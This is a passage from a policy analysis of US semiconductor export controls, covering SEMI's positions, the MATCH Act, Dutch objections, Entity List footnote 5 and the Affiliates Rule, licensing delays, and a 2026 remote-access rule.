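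If the summary is accurate, Manocha was describing two separate complaints. The first is that a competitor gets the order a company refuses, which matching controls address. The second is a doubt that refusing the order makes anyone safer. Matching controls don't address that doubt, and a company that holds it may object even more if other governments adopt the same restriction. SEMI's public documents usually combine the two complaints by saying that unilateral controls are both unfair and ineffective.

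He also reportedly said that China's efforts to close the technology gap did not surprise him, since China had worked on this for years and was acting in its own interests.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, which would press allies to close the gaps SEMI had described. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, leads the bill in the House, and its supporters in the Senate include Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat.

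As introduced, the bill would ban exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted by law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It would also cover servicing. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, BIS would have to extend US jurisdiction to all allied chipmaking tools built with American technology, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill.

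The sponsors' reasoning is very close to SEMI's. Senator Ricketts said in a statement that US equipment controls were stronger than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last" (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). He also argued that Beijing easily evades restrictions on individual companies by using front companies, which is a reason for covering the whole country. A finding in the *MATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) calls for close work with allies to prevent gaps and "ensure a level global playing field", almost the same phrase Manocha used in 2021.

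Even so, the bill differs from SEMI's 2023 request in important ways.

| | SEMI's filing, January 2023 | MATCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Expected allied tool lists to be "largely ineffective" on their own | China-wide ban on DUV lithography systems, as introduced |
| Factories | Allies should control advanced-chip factories more broadly | Names five Chinese companies as restricted |
| Servicing | Allies should restrict their own engineers | Allied companies would need US permission to service restricted tools, as negotiated by December 2026 |
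| If allies refuse | Washington should license more American sales | Washington would extend its rules to allied tools |

The last row matters most because SEMI's fallback would have equalised treatment by letting American companies sell more, while the bill would do it by stopping foreign companies from selling. The bill would use the same kind of rule that SEMI asked Raimondo to correct in 2021, on a much larger scale. If the Netherlands and Japan matched the US restrictions within 150 days, the control would be plurilateral, though they would have accepted it under threat. If they refused, the US would apply the control to their companies unilaterally.

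Another finding in the bill is that toolmakers in adversary countries should not benefit from American or allied "technology or components". This goes further than SEMI's concern with advanced factories, because it would also affect suppliers that sell parts to Chinese toolmakers.

SEMI does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill. Its 2026 policy priorities call for "narrowly tailored, multilateral export controls", a phrase that both supporters and opponents could quote. A countrywide ban is hard to call narrowly tailored, but the allied deadline is closer to what SEMI asked for in 2023. SEMI's American toolmakers would probably welcome the deadline, while its European and Japanese members would have good reason to resist any endorsement. The vague wording of the priorities lets SEMI avoid choosing between the two groups.

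The Dutch government does not accept that the bill would make controls multilateral. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 18 November 2026 that the government considered the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen, speaking in Beijing on 25 November, insisted that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, voiced serious concerns on 30 November. People's Daily Online belongs to China's Communist Party and has an obvious interest in a transatlantic quarrel, but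 the Dutch objections it reports match those in the other coverage.

The Netherlands also has a lot of money at stake. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. That estimate assumed the bill would bar ASML from both selling and servicing machines in China. The softer servicing rule could reduce the loss, depending on how often Washington gave permission.

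Sponsors can reply that years of negotiation did not close the servicing gap, and that the Dutch government has little reason to close it without pressure. But that pressure could make allies less willing to help elsewhere. Kilcrease, writing before the bill, described goodwill between allies as hard to measure but "not trivial" for cooperation on China.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the bill, and points out that controls written into law would be much harder to change than those an administration can revise by itself. By early December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, Faisal (2026) reported the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales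 to China*. Congress had not yet passed the package, so the 150-day deadline was not in force.

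## Entity listings, licences and the rules since December 2024

SEMI has complained since 2020, before the current chip controls existed, about how the US government writes and runs its export rules. Matching controls abroad would not fix these problems. A Dutch ban on exporting the same machine does not help an American exporter who has waited six months for a licence or cannot tell whether a customer belongs to a listed company.

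### Listings and licences in the 2021 letter

In April 2020 nine industry groups asked Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, to publish any new chip controls as proposals first, so companies could comment before the rules took effect. SEMI was one of the nine, according to ETCentric's *Semiconductor Industry Is Questioning U.S. Export Controls*. In the letter, which the Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) published, the groups warned that abrupt changes would create uncertainty.

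That August the Commerce Department widened its restrictions on Huawei anyway, with immediate effect. SEMI asked for a longer "savings clause" of 120 days, which would let companies ship goods already in production under the old rules. It also asked for predictable licence decisions and more flexibility for sales unrelated to 5G.

In his January 2021 letter to Gina Raimondo, Manocha criticised the first Trump administration for a "highly unusual process" with little public input. He singled out 2020 rules restricting sales to more than 100 entities that Washington linked to the Chinese military. Companies had no chance to comment on those rules "either before or after implementation", according to CGTN's *Chip industry group urges U.S. to review export controls on China* (2021), a Chinese state media report that draws on Reuters.

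Press accounts differ on what SEMI requested. eeNews Europe reported that it called for the government to rescind the latest expansion of the Entity List. In its own summary of the letter, SEMI described a narrower request, to correct "unintended controls" from the August 2020 expansion of General Prohibition Three, the part of the regulations that contains the foreign direct product rule. Freifeld likewise described a request to correct the August rule on Huawei. eeNews Europe probably confused the two measures, which is easy to do because the Huawei rule applied to companies on the Entity List. SEMI objected to how the government had restricted the 100-odd military-linked entities, but there is no good evidence that it asked for their removal.

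Two months earlier, in comments to BIS in November 2020, SEMI had argued for controls on particular buyers. It wrote that the government should not restrict a whole technology when "more targeted end-use or end-user controls" could deal with the security concern. An Entity List entry is an end-user control. SEMI's objection is therefore to how the government chooses and announces the names, and to how long an exporter then waits for a licence.

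Manocha told Raimondo that licence delays were de facto denials. In a hypothetical case, a Chinese factory wants an etching machine running in eight months, and an American toolmaker needs four months to build and install it once it has a licence. If BIS approves the sale in three months, the machine is ready a month early. If BIS takes seven months, the machine is ready three months late, even though the application succeeded. A Japanese supplier that needs no licence can finish in month four, so a sensible customer orders from Japan, and the American company withdraws its application without BIS having refused it. Delay can have this effect whenever a rival has a comparable machine and the customer has a deadline.

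SEMI also complained about a backlog of classification requests, in which an exporter asks BIS which control code applies to a product. Until BIS answers, the exporter may not know whether it needs a licence. SEMI's summary contains no figures for either backlog, so it is hard to tell how many sales exporters lost because of them. Faster decisions would also help only some applicants, because BIS now applies a presumption of denial to licences for advanced Chinese chip plants and would usually refuse them anyway.

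### December 2024 and the joint letter

SEMI responded to the October 2023 rules on the day they came out. Searches found no such statement from SEMI alone or from Manocha about the much larger package of 2 December 2024.

SEMI did object six weeks later, in a letter to President Biden dated 13 January 2025, which the National Foreign Trade Council published as *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025). The five other signatories included SIA and the National Association of Manufacturers. All six complained that the December equipment rule had taken effect immediately while it was "still open for public comment", and that BIS was about to expand it without consulting industry. They also objected to the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that BIS had released that day, and asked Biden to stop publishing such rules in "the 11th hour" of his term.

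The letter is the nearest thing to a SEMI position on the December package, although Manocha's name is not on it and SEMI shares responsibility for its wording with five other groups. Most of it concerns procedure, which may be why SEMI could sign. The exemptions for some allied countries gave SEMI's members conflicting interests in the package's content, but all of them could agree that they wanted to see rules before having to comply with them.

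The complaint about timing is accurate but slightly overstated. BIS made the equipment rule effective on 2 December and invited comments until 31 January, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with most of the equipment controls. Friedman, O'Casey and Xing (2024) report in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* that the 140 new listings came in a separate final rule. Final rules ordinarily carry no comment period. The listings rule also removed three companies from the Validated End-User programme, which lets pre-approved customers receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment.

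On 16 January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published a rule that amended its December rule and set new checks for companies that make or package advanced chips for others. It also gave industry until 14 March to comment on the December rule. By then the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) docket held 13 comments, including one the Semiconductor Industry Association filed on 28 February, according to its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025). Searches found no comment from SEMI.

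The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. The signatories had warned that the next administration would inherit rules it had not helped write, which is roughly what happened. It is not known whether their letter influenced the decision.

### Whether advance notice defeats the purpose

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows BIS to change the regulations without prior notice and comment. In its standing policy, on its page *Trade & Export Control*, SEMI asks only that the government "strive" to let industry comment before changes take effect.

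The main argument against even a 60-day comment period is stockpiling. For the December rule, it would have given Chinese factories two months to buy the machines on the list. A commentator in ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* goes further and thinks Washington already consults too much. On this account, officials negotiate with industry and allied governments until everyone can accept more than 200 pages of rules. That allows only about one update a year, and in the meantime China finds the loopholes and builds up stocks.

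If that description is right, the signatories of the January letter were wrong, at least about December, to suggest that officials had left industry out. But informal talks favour companies with Washington offices, and a small supplier of valves or chemicals may hear nothing until the rule appears.

Keeping draft rules secret has not prevented stockpiling, since Chinese chipmakers bought equipment early whenever they expected new controls. Publishing drafts would still make it worse, because buyers would know which machines to stockpile. The case for inviting comment before issuing a rule is stronger where stockpiling is not the main danger, as with rules about who owns a customer or how a chip packager checks its clients.

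Comments can also improve a rule after it takes effect, but slowly. BIS took a year to narrow its 2022 control on parts for Chinese toolmaking, and companies had to obey the broad version in the meantime.

### How a footnote 5 listing works

An ordinary Entity List entry restricts only goods already under US jurisdiction. If the buyer's entry carries footnote 5, the restriction also covers many foreign-made machines.

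Suppose a South Korean company makes a cleaning machine with no American parts except a control chip, which a Taiwanese factory made using American equipment. The machine is on BIS's longer list of tools, and a Chinese plant that makes only older chips wants to buy it. If the plant is not on the Entity List, or has only an ordinary listing, the Korean company needs no US licence because the machine is outside US jurisdiction. If the listing has a footnote 5, the chip alone brings the machine under US rules, and the company needs a licence. A Japanese company selling an identical machine from Japan would not need one, because Japan is exempt.

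The exporter therefore has to check the customer's name, the footnote, the origin of the chips in its own product and whether its home country is exempt. The exemption can change without any action by the exporter. Rhodium Group noted that Germany had resisted aligning its controls with the American ones, and that Washington could respond by revoking Germany's exemption.

Footnote 5 is otherwise close to the targeted end-user control that SEMI recommended in 2020, because it applies only to organisations that BIS has named. Congress's most determined critics of China think such listings cover too little. Two days after the package came out, the House China Select Committee (2024) wrote to Raimondo welcoming the listing of "some of Huawei's semiconductor facilities", which it had requested earlier that year. A company can still buy through any plants that are not listed.

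### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, a listing did not automatically extend to a company's subsidiaries. Cleary Gottlieb's *US Significantly Expands Export Control Restricted Party Lists to Reach Affiliates* gives the example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia. An exporter could supply the office without a licence unless BIS had listed the office separately or the exporter had information that the goods were meant for the Chinese company.

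The Affiliates Rule, issued on 29 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by one or more companies on the Entity List or the Military End-User List. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release, *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), that this closed a "significant loophole". The argument is hard to dismiss because, when restrictions cover only listed companies, owners can register new ones far faster than the government can list them.

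Exporters have to work out which companies the rule covers. Suppose two listed companies own 30% and 20% of a new Chinese toolmaker. Their stakes add up to 50%, so the rule covers the toolmaker even though it isn't listed itself. An exporter has to discover both stakes, possibly through several layers of holding companies. If one owner then sells one percentage point to an unlisted investor, the automatic restriction ends, but the exporter must still investigate because BIS treats a significant minority stake as a warning sign. The rule therefore makes evasion harder but not impossible, and leaves honest exporters less certain about whom they may supply.

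BIS again asked for comments on the Affiliates Rule only after it had taken effect. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) filed its response on 29 October, and its first recommendation was to avoid unilateral controls. Searches found no SEMI statement on the rule. SEMI did have staff time for Washington policy around then. When President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for skilled workers ten days before the rule, SEMI issued a statement and began organising a joint letter. The fee hurts most members' American operations in the same way, whereas the rule probably affects members differently, because SEMI has both Chinese members and American members that compete with Chinese toolmakers.

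Manocha opened SEMICON West, SEMI's American trade show, eight days after the Affiliates Rule came out. According to 3D InCites' *Geopolitical Changes, Sustainability Progress and Collaboration Efforts at SEMICON West 2025* (2025), he told the audience that geopolitical problems come and go, and that no single chief executive, company or country could overcome the industry's obstacles alone. He also gave an interview at the show, published as Liu and Chen's *SEMI president says semiconductor future extends beyond US-China rivalry*, but no remarks by him about the rule have come to light. The summary of his February 2026 podcast with Nenni (2026), *Podcast EP333*, mentions recruitment, energy use, hazardous chemicals and cybersecurity, but not export controls. His 2021 letter appears to be his last detailed statement on listings and licences.

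The first prediction was soon half right. On 10 November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the truce between Washington and Beijing.

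Exporters got relief through diplomacy, not the comment process. BIS granted it without prior notice, under the same legal power it uses to impose controls. An American company that accepts an order in December 2026 for delivery in March cannot know whether it will need a licence by then.

### The remote-access rule and SEMI's requests in 2026

Like earlier rules, the rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect first, on 19 November 2026, with comments due 60 days later. The law firm Morrison Foerster told clients in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that some of the changes came as a surprise.

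Most of the rule concerns data centres, but one part affects chipmakers and packaging companies, which SEMI represents. Since January 2025 these companies have had to presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The new rule leaves them fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer lacks US approval. Tien Wu, the chair of SEMI's board, runs a packaging company with an interest in the question. Searches found no SEMI statement on the rule, though the comment period runs into January 2027.

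Data centres already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters now also need licences for many shipments to five more countries. In 2021, SEMI was already criticising the agency that handles these applications for being slow.

SEMI made licensing one of its main subjects in Washington in 2026. In early March it brought 85 industry representatives there to visit 120 congressional offices and meet officials from BIS and other agencies. ESD Alliance slides list "Export Licensing Transparency" among the five priorities for the visit, without defining it. The phrase could mean publishing how long decisions take, or telling applicants why BIS has refused them. In December 2025 SEMI had also suggested "expedited licensing" in its advice to the Commerce Department on a programme to promote American AI exports. Faster licensing for favoured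 exports would be easier to win than general reform, but would do little for a company selling etching machines to China.

The slides also mention BIS's technical advisory committees, through which industry specialists advise the agency on matters such as the performance limits in a rule. SEMI's staff described the government's engagement with the committees as limited. They noted proposals in Congress to restore the committees' use and give BIS more resources in the 2027 budget, but presented these as developments to watch and did not list them as SEMI's own demands.

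Reviving the committees would still partly answer the objection about stockpiling, because they can meet in closed session. Engineers could tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that a technical limit covers the wrong machine without showing Chinese buyers a draft. The committees would have less influence over rules that BIS does not write. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's announcement of the remote-access rule, attributed both the rule's text and the order to issue it to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.
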